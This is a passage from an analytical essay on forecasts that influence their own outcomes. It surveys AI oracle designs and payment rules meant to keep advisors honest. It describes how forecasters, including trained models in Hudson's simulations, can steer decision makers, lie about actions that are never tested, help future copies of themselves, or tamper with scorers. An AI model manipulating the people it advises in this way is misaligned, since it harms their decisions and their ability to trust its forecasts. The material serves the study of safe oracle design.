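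A decision maker has to do more to get a useful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors try the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. Even then, reading a forecast can change how well people carry out the action. Suppose the discouraged launch team takes care half the time when it hears no forecast. The oracle correctly predicts a 35 percent chance of success if the forecast goes unread, but the team gives up when it reads this number, and the chance falls to 10 percent. Keeping the forecast from the team would solve this problem, because the team would then behave the same way whether or not the manager had read it.

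Hiding an oracle's answer also works only if people don't look for it elsewhere. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which people read the second one's forecast. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect this to be hard to avoid, since people who want an answer will rephrase the question and ask again.

They add that oracles belonging to different companies can cause the same problem. Suppose two oracles predict the profit of the company that would have earned 6, and investors react to either forecast in the same way. If the first publishes 6, the second should predict 7.8. The first should then predict 8.88, and the forecasts climb towards the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though each oracle ignores its own influence. If there were several self-fulfilling forecasts, the oracles could end up at any stable one. Asking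 about a world in which no oracle can exist would avoid this, but Hudson and Treutlein say nobody knows how to train a system to answer such questions. That world might also be too different from ours for the answers to be useful.

A forum debate, *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, raises the objection that the oracle learns slowly. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 useful scores. Scoring the published answers as zero might also teach it the wrong lesson. Other participants reply that developers can train it on older data first and leave the published answers unscored. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that the design doesn't need a reward and could use a simple system that predicts the next item in a sequence.

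Another objection is that an oracle might care about the rewards of later copies of itself, and so use a published answer to help them. The proposed fix is to build an oracle that cares only about the current question, but participants in the debate disagree about how hard that is. The design also assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automated scorer. One advantage of the design is that the draw takes place after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't behave well only on the questions that count.

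### Treating the released forecast as an action

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation LawZero, lets people read every forecast that passes a safety check. It separates the trained predictor from the "scaffold", an ordinary program that decides what to release. The predictor has to answer questions such as "How likely is this launch to succeed if we release a forecast of 60 percent?" In symbols, this is

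Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability, y the outcome, x the known facts and Q̃ the number released. A forecast q is correct if this probability equals q.

In effect, "release a forecast of q" becomes an action, and the predictor gives a conditional forecast for each q. The team's reaction is an effect of that action, so the company doesn't have to list the different ways of launching. It does need a predictor that can model how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest training for this partly with small artificial situations in which forecasts affect their own outcomes.

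With the discouraged team, the predictor would identify two correct forecasts, 10 and 60 percent. The scaffold then has to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as releasing the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the company counts a failed launch as a harm, this rule selects 60 percent. With the complacent team, no forecast is correct, and the design allows the scaffold to release the closest one, which is just under 50 percent and keeps the team careful. The Brier score favours a forecast of exactly 50 percent, which would not keep them careful.

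The developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining starting assumptions, called the prior, with those data. The developers are not allowed to favour one version of the predictor because of what its forecasts caused, or even because it made smaller errors after release. The results of past forecasts can enter a later training set, but only as ordinary records.

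This doesn't remove the choice among correct forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies training that blocks any learning signal from passing through a forecast's effect on the world, which, as the title states, leads to fixed points. When there are several fixed points, something still has to select one. Hudson and Treutlein also object that asking an oracle to select the forecast best for people brings back the problem of specifying what is good for people, which oracles were meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues propose making the choice in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. This works well for a launch that everyone wants to succeed, but it is harder for a house-price forecast, where one correct number may favour buyers and another sellers.

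Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the predictor from developing hidden preferences about the future, so they define a property called consequence-invariance. It concerns swaps of possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives each event the same probability that it gives the replacement event when the given facts are swapped in the same way. The Bayesian posterior has this property. A partly trained predictor may not, so the design requires only that the training process treat a predictor and its swapped version alike.

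In their example, a marker moves one step left or right each turn. If the released forecast for a step to the right is between 25 and 75 percent, it becomes the actual chance of that step, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker towards position 5 by forecasting 75 percent when the marker is to the left of 5 and 25 percent when it is to the right. A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this, because its forecast of a step to the right at position 3 must equal its forecast of a step to the left at position −3, and at position 0 it must forecast 50 percent.

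But it could still pull the marker towards 0, because pulling towards 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. A successful launch and a failed one are rarely mirror images, so the property may not settle which of the discouraged team's two forecasts to release, in which case the choice depends on the scaffold's rule.

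One might also worry that training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The informal case for a tiny R is that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. If a harm required 10,000 independent mistakes, each with a 1 percent chance, its probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem assumes that C is limited, but not that the mistakes are independent. A single forecast can start a bank run, so the argument from coordination doesn't cover that kind of harm.

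The scaffold has a separate check for such cases. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing a forecast would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing, and withholds the forecast if the increase is too large. Suppose the bank has a 10 percent chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing "90 percent" would raise the odds of a run from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, while printing "10 percent" would leave them unchanged. The check assumes that releasing nothing is safe, which may be false if a hospital is waiting for a warning. Small increases can also add up. Fifty forecasts that each raised the odds by 10 percent could together turn a 1 percent risk into a 54 percent risk, and Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that the total increase stays within a limit.

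The design allows the scaffold to publish an explanation with the number, so the released forecast can itself be a coarse action. The explanation can change the outcome, like the earlier note naming a fault to check, so the predictor would have to forecast the effect of the whole message.

A predictor of this kind could also help a company that prefers to keep its list of actions. The company could ask how likely "launch" is to succeed after a forecast of 10, 35 or 60 percent. If the answers differ, the forecast can affect success even when the action is fixed, and the company can decide whether to split "launch" into finer actions before anyone on the team reads a forecast. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the forecast has no such effect, because they come from the predictor whose influence the company is trying to limit.

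## Paying an advisor when the choice of action can be steered

Even if every action on a company's list has one fixed chance of success, the advisor can influence the outcome by lying about an action to dissuade the company from taking it. The company then never tests the lie because it never takes that action.

Researchers have proposed several ways of paying advisors that remove the reason to lie. Each has a drawback, and most of the proofs assume that the actions have no leaks. Applying the payment rules to the launch teams, an example not taken from the papers, shows how much of each guarantee still holds when an action is coarse.

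### Lying about the action nobody takes

Suppose one action succeeds 50 percent of the time and another 25 percent, and the company takes whichever has the higher forecast. Othman and Sandholm introduced this example in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues restate it with the Brier score. If the advisor reports both chances honestly, the company takes the better action and the advisor's average score is −0.25. If the advisor instead reports 20 percent for the better action and 25 percent for the worse one, the company takes the worse one and the average score rises to about −0.19. The lie halves the company's chance of success, but the advisor's record looks perfect because the company can only check forecasts for the action it takes, and those are correct.

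This 20 percent forecast is false, unlike the 10 percent forecast that kept the company from launching with the discouraged team. Splitting the actions more finely wouldn't help, because neither has a leak.

As Hudson states the result, Othman and Sandholm proved that if the company always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the company takes the best action and that the advisor is honest about it. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels of the outcomes, such as "success" and "failure", leaves the scores unchanged, so it pays as much for correctly forecasting certain failure as for correctly forecasting certain success. Under the Brier score, an advisor would therefore rather see the company take an action that always fails than one that succeeds half the time.

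Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result by letting the company choose in other ways. For practically any ordinary scoring rule, they construct a way of choosing under which the advisor does best by misreporting the forecast even for the action the company takes. For example, the company might take the worse action only if the forecast for the better one is at most 40 percent and the forecast for the worse one is at least 40 percent. Honest forecasts then score −0.25 on average. Reporting 40 percent for both actions scores −0.21, even though the company takes the worse action and can see that its forecast was 15 points too high.

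Competition between forecasters doesn't remove the problem by itself. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action. Each trader earns money by improving on the previous forecast, and the organisers cancel bets on actions that aren't taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier traders have put the chance of a profit at two-thirds for solar and 40 percent for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is only one-third.

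This trader can profit from knowing that solar is a bad investment only if the company invests in solar. If the trader tells the truth, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because they added nothing to the wind forecast. The trader can earn money by correcting the solar forecast while falsely claiming that wind has no chance of a profit, because the company then invests in solar and pays for the correction.

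### Giving every action a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, remove the incentive by having the company choose partly at random. Every action must have some chance of being the one it takes, and the company divides the advisor's score by that chance. Write d_a for the probability of taking action a, F_a for the forecast and P_a for the real chance of success. The advisor's average payment is then

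Σ_a d_a × S(F_a, P_a) / d_a = Σ_a S(F_a, P_a).

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor expects the same payment as if the company had tried every action once. The 2014 paper compares the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, students will neglect the others. But if the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be marked, students do best by working equally hard on all of them.

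In the example with success rates of 50 and 25 percent, suppose the company takes the action with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the other action 10 percent of the time. With weights, honest forecasts earn the advisor −0.4375 on average, while reporting 20 percent for the better action earns −0.5275, which is 0.09 less. Without weights, the same lie earns −0.203 and honest forecasts earn −0.244, so randomising alone does not remove the incentive to lie. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example in which the company chooses at random a third of the time.

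The 2011 paper also proves that a payment rule can give advisors in a decision market a strict reason to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. An advisor loses nothing by misreporting on an action that the company will certainly not take.

To keep the advisor honest, the company must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. With the 90 percent rule, this lowers its chance of success from 50 to 47.5 percent. It could take the worse action less often, but the weights would then grow. If an action has one chance in a thousand of being chosen, the company multiplies the score by a thousand when it takes that action. As the probability approaches zero, the amount the company might have to pay grows without limit.

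Chen and colleagues also doubt that a company would keep its promise. A manager who asks which of two developers is more likely to finish on time has to be willing to hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". The 2014 paper shows that the promise is slightly easier to keep, because the manager needn't fix the probabilities in advance. The advisors only need to know that every action will have some chance of being chosen and that the manager will weight the scores correctly.

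A long list of actions makes the method far more expensive. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest probability the company can afford to give an action by dividing the most it might owe for that action, before weighting, by its budget. If the company might owe up to $100 for any of the 1,048,576 ways of launching a product, it would need a budget of about $105 million even to choose among them completely at random, and over $1 billion to take its favourite 90 percent of the time. The company may have written such a long list to remove leaks, but it then can't afford honest forecasts for every action on the list.

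*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the randomness by scoring forecasts of a proxy, something related to each action's consequences that the company can observe whatever it decides. The score then doesn't depend on the decision, so the company can always take its favourite action. But the company has to find such a proxy, which may be hard for a launch that never happens.

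With a coarse action, the weights cancel the advisor's influence on whether the company launches, but not on how the team launches. Recall that the discouraged team takes care only if the launch forecast is at least 50 percent, and that holding off succeeds 30 percent of the time. Correct forecasts of 60 percent for launching and 30 percent for holding off earn a weighted score of

−0.24 − 0.21 = −0.45.

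Forecasts of 10 and 30 percent are also correct and earn −0.30, so the advisor prefers them and the company usually holds off. The weights do stop the advisor from lying about holding off, because the false forecast of 5 percent that earlier drew the company into a careless launch would now reduce what the advisor earns by 0.0625.

### Paying the advisor when the company succeeds

A company can also pay the advisor for good results instead of accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. The simplest way to get an honest recommendation is to give shares in the project to the expert, who then earns more when the company does. The company doesn't need to randomize its choice, because an expert who talks it out of its best action also earns less.

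A fixed number of shares gives the expert no reason to forecast accurately, but selling the shares at a rising price does. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, the expert can buy fractions of a share, and x shares cost x²/2 dollars in total. If the project has a chance p of succeeding, the expert's average profit is

px − x²/2,

which is highest when x = p. The number of shares therefore reveals what the expert believes. An expert who recommends the action with a 50 percent chance of success buys half a share and makes 12.5 cents on average. Recommending the action with a 25 percent chance would make only about 3 cents.

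Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company can't get much more than this. Besides the recommendation, such a payment rule can give the expert a strict reason to be honest only about the recommended action's expected utility, which is the average value of its results to the company. It can also reward forecasts of private evidence that the company will see before it acts. Suppose a launch could be a flop worth nothing, a modest success worth $1 or a hit worth $2. A certain modest success then has the same expected utility as an even chance of a flop or a hit. The company couldn't pay the expert to reveal which it faces, because any reward for accuracy about such details would also make actions with predictable results more attractive to recommend.

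Boeken and colleagues show how to get around this limit if the company knows that its actions differ in expected utility by more than some amount Δ. It can pay the advisor the utility it receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a bonus for accuracy of at most Δ:

payment = U + Δ × S.

Advice that leads to a worse action then loses the advisor more than the entire bonus. In the example with success rates of 50 and 25 percent, the gap is 0.25, so any bonus smaller than that works. The advisor does best by leading the company to the better action and forecasting its result accurately. Forecasts for the other action are still unreliable, since the company never tests them.

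Both versions require the company to assign a numerical value to every outcome. This is easy when the outcomes are profits, but harder for a hospital, or for someone who wants a very capable AI system's advice on decisions that affect many people. Hudson considers assigning these values one of the central difficulties in making such systems safe, and prefers symmetric scoring rules because they don't require it. The company can wait to apply its own values until it has seen full forecasts for every action, but it eventually has to value the outcome it gets.

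Hiring several experts adds a further restriction. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if a mechanism has to work whatever the experts might know, it cannot let any expert profit from the project's failure, so experts cannot bet against the project. The company also cannot pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as prediction markets do, so an expert whose information proves useless may still earn as much as one who changes the decision. The company can avoid overpaying only by estimating in advance how valuable each expert's information is likely to be and setting the number of shares accordingly.

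Payment by results works better than weighting when actions are coarse, at least if the company wants good outcomes more than correct forecasts. An advisor with a share in the launch wants the discouraged team to be careful, so it will forecast at least 50 percent. With the rising share price, it does best by forecasting exactly 60 percent, which is correct. The pessimistic forecast that did well under the Brier score loses the advisor money under this scheme.

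The complacent team takes care only if the launch forecast is below 50 percent. A launch succeeds 60 percent of the time if the team takes care and 10 percent if it doesn't, so no launch forecast is correct. An advisor with a fixed share can forecast 40 percent for launching and 30 percent for holding off. The company then launches and the team takes care, whereas a launch forecast of 60 percent would have made the team careless. The payment rule therefore rewards a false forecast, and the company benefits from it. But a manager who relied on the 40 percent forecast to decide how much stock to order would order too little.

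This fits what Boeken and colleagues prove. Paying the advisor the company's utility aligns their interests even if the forecast affects the outcome directly. But it guarantees that a correct forecast is among the best-paid ones only if there are no leaks. Aligning the advisor with the payment becomes dangerous if the payment leaves out something the company cares about. Suppose a success is worth $200,000 and a careful launch costs $110,000 more than a careless one. Taking care raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which is worth only $100,000. An advisor paid per success will still use its forecasts to make the team careful, and the company will lose an average of $10,000 per launch.

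### Making advisors compete

Hudson's method keeps the symmetric scoring rule but uses two or more advisors who know the same facts. With two, each one's payment is its own score minus the other's:

payment to advisor 1 = S(F₁, y) − S(F₂, y),

where F₁ and F₂ are their forecasts for the action the company took and y is the result. With more advisors, each one's payment is its own score minus the average of the others'. The payments always add up to zero, which makes the competition zero-sum.

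Steering the company towards a predictable action no longer benefits an advisor, because it raises both advisors' scores equally. An advisor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about the action the company takes.

The company also has to decide what to do when the forecasts differ. In Hudson's main theorem, the company believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the company takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every advisor is honest about that action.

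The proof considers the two ways advisors could mislead the company. One is to overstate a bad action's chance of success. Suppose both advisors report 70 percent for an action that actually succeeds 25 percent of the time, and the company takes it. Either advisor can switch to the truth without changing the decision, because the company still believes the other one. The switch earns that advisor 0.2025, the square of the rival's 0.45 error.

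The advisors could also understate the best action's chance of success. Suppose both report 20 percent for the action that succeeds half the time. If one switches to 50 percent, the company believes the more favourable forecast and takes the better action, and the honest advisor gains 0.09. Since an advisor can always earn zero by copying its rival, neither will accept a loss, so the advisors cannot sustain either lie.

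Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that guarantees both the best action and honesty about it must be zero-sum. Honest forecasts are therefore unlikely to come about by accident.

The company may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast. For two advisors, Hudson proves the same result when the company averages their forecasts, provided its preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. With three or more advisors, one honest advisor may not move the average far enough for the company to choose the best action. The result then holds only if groups of advisors can coordinate, or if the company sometimes leaves an advisor out of the average at random.

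Advisors still have only a weak reason to be honest about actions the company doesn't take, although a rival can exploit a very large lie. If the company wants reliable forecasts for some of these actions, it can choose at random among those it would be willing to take. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require any chance of taking a disastrous action. Hudson also describes a rule that makes advisors strictly honest about everything, in which the company takes an action the advisors disagree about whenever there is one. But real advisors always disagree slightly, so the company would choose almost without regard to what it wants.

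Hudson's result depends heavily on the assumption that all the advisors know the true probabilities. In his competition, an advisor can profit from a failed launch if its rival was more optimistic, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem seems to rule out. The results are compatible because the theorem covers experts who might have any information, while in Hudson's model an advisor who lies always competes against a rival who knows the truth. Hudson leaves advisors with different information to future work, and considers such differences less worrying when both advisors are part of the same AI model.

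Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a decision maker chose actions at random, with higher probability for those with higher predicted utility. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasting models so that they could learn from their effect on the decision.

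Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the decision maker's choice. They became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but after an early improvement their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising. Hudson explains that the errors were self-reinforcing, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved for all eight actions and utility kept rising.

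One version of the training had each model compete against a frozen copy of itself. The copy always makes the same forecasts as the model, so their scores are equal whichever action the decision maker takes, and the model can gain from a small improvement in accuracy but not from a small change in the decision. Another version switched off random parts of the network to get two different forecasts from one model. When Hudson retrained models that had already learned to steer, this second version removed the steering faster than blocking the models from learning through their effect on the decision. The main results also held with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts and with more than two forecasts at a time.

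In that simulated world, each action's outcome probabilities are fixed once the situation is known, as the theorem requires. A coarse action breaks this assumption. Suppose two advisors forecast the launch, the company averages their forecasts, and the discouraged team takes care if the average is at least 50 percent. Both honestly report 30 percent for holding off. The table starts from each pair of correct launch forecasts and shows what happens when one advisor switches.

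| Launch forecasts | Average | What happens | Chance of success | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 60% | Careful launch | 60% | |
| 10% and 60% | 35% | Careless launch | 10% | 0.25 |
| 10% and 10% | 10% | The company holds off | 30% | |
| 100% and 10% | 55% | Careful launch | 60% | 0.09 |

If both advisors forecast 60 percent and one switches to 10 percent, the switch makes the team careless. The switching advisor's forecast is then correct and its rival's is 50 points too high, so it gains 0.25. If both forecast 10 percent and one switches to 100 percent, the company launches and the team takes care. The switching advisor's forecast is 40 points too high, but its rival's is 50 points too low, so it gains 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. It would gain more, 0.16, by switching to 90 percent.

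So neither honest pair is stable. In fact, no fixed pair of forecasts is stable, because whatever launch forecast one advisor gives, the other can find a better reply. Competition has given each advisor a new reason to influence the team, which is to make the other's forecast wrong.

This is consistent with Hudson's theorem, which assumes that each action has the same outcome probabilities whatever the advisors report, but it shows that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to actions with leaks. Training might not find these moves, because it usually changes a model's forecasts in small steps, and a small step away from either honest pair gains nothing. A model that searches through possible answers for the one with the highest reward could still find them.

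The outcome also depends on what the team hears. If the company believes the more favourable launch forecast, and the team hears only that one, the 60 percent pair is stable. An advisor that switches to 10 percent no longer affects the team and loses 0.25. The 10 percent pair is unstable, since either advisor gains 0.25 by switching to 60 percent. Believing the more favourable forecast therefore leads the discouraged team to its better result. This doesn't work for the complacent team, because no launch forecast is correct for it.

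### Removing the reward for predictability

The Brier score rewards predictability because its average penalty is the squared error (p − q)² plus q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the real chance of success. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the squared error, which they call the divergence between the forecast and what it leads to.

The company doesn't know q, so it has to estimate the divergence from several cases with the same forecast. If a share p̂ of n cases succeed, the estimate is

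(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the observed share. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the observed share will usually differ slightly from it, which adds q(1 − q)/n to the squared error on average. The second term has the same average, so the two cancel. Suppose the advisor forecasts 50 percent and six launches out of ten succeed. The squared error is 0.01, the correction is about 0.027, and the estimated penalty is about −0.017. A single batch can give a negative penalty, but over many batches the penalty averages out to the true divergence.

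This gives the advisor the right incentive with as few as two cases for each action taken, but with so few cases the payments are very noisy. Even with ten cases and a real success rate of 50 percent, the estimate for a correct forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.037, nearly as large as the average penalty of 0.04 for a forecast that is 20 percentage points off. Boeken and colleagues confirmed in simulations with 2 to 46 cases that their estimate is right on average, while the uncorrected version is not. The method suits a hospital that treats many similar patients, but not a company that faces a decision once.

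In the example with success rates of 50 and 25 percent, honest forecasts now have an average penalty of zero. So does reporting 20 percent for the better action and 25 percent for the worse one, because the company takes the worse action and finds the forecast correct. The advisor no longer gains by steering the company away from its best action, but doesn't lose either. If the company instead takes the action with the lower forecast 10 percent of the time, the lie has an average penalty of 0.009. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require the company to know the exact probabilities or multiply any payments.

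Scoring by divergence doesn't require forecast-invariance. Boeken and colleagues prove that it works as long as some forecast is correct for the actions the company might take after hearing it. With the discouraged team, forecasting 60 percent for launching leads to a careful launch and no penalty. Forecasting 10 percent leads the company to hold off, and there is again no penalty, because the advisor has correctly forecast a 30 percent chance of success for holding off. Divergence scoring improves on the Brier score, which favoured the pessimistic forecast, but it leaves the advisor indifferent between the two and so gives the advisor no reason to choose the one that doubles the company's chance of success.

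With the complacent team, the advisor prefers the worse result. The most accurate launch forecast that still leads to a launch is just under 50 percent. The team then takes care and succeeds 60 percent of the time, so the advisor receives a penalty of about 0.01. The advisor can avoid this penalty by forecasting 20 percent for launching and 30 percent for holding off. The company then holds off, and the only forecast it can check is correct. The advisor therefore does better when it steers the company away from an action that has no correct forecast.

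Both answers would change if the advisor also earned a small payment, say 0.05, whenever the company succeeded. With the discouraged team, a careful launch would then be worth 0.03 to the advisor on average, and holding off would be worth 0.015. With the complacent team, the careful launch would be worth about 0.02 after the penalty, still more than the 0.015 for holding off. The company would again have to define success, but it could rely mainly on accuracy and use its values only to choose between forecasts that are about equally accurate.

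### Refitting the forecasts to the latest results

Developers fit many forecasting systems to recent records and refit them when new results come in, rather than having them look for the best-paid answer. Boeken and colleagues show that one round of fitting is enough if there are no leaks and every action has some chance of being taken after any forecast. With enough data and a suitable model, the fitted forecasts are then correct, refitting leaves them unchanged, and they earn the most under any payment rule that strictly rewards correct forecasts.

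With a coarse action, the result depends on how people respond. Suppose the company always launches, starts with a forecast of 40 percent, and replaces each forecast with the success rate that followed it.

| Team | Starting forecast | After one refit | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Complacent | 40% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Proportional | 40% | 30% | 25% | 22.5% |
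| Unmoved | 40% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The theorem's result holds only for the unmoved team, which ignores the forecast. For the proportional team, which takes care with a probability equal to the forecast, each refit halves the gap between the success rate and 20 percent. The complacent team's success rate alternates between 60 and 10 percent indefinitely, and a company that sees the rate jump after every refit has good reason to suspect a leak. With the discouraged team there is no such warning sign, because after the first refit the forecast of 10 percent comes true every time. If the company had started with a forecast of 55 percent, the first refit would have given 60 percent, and that forecast would have kept coming true.
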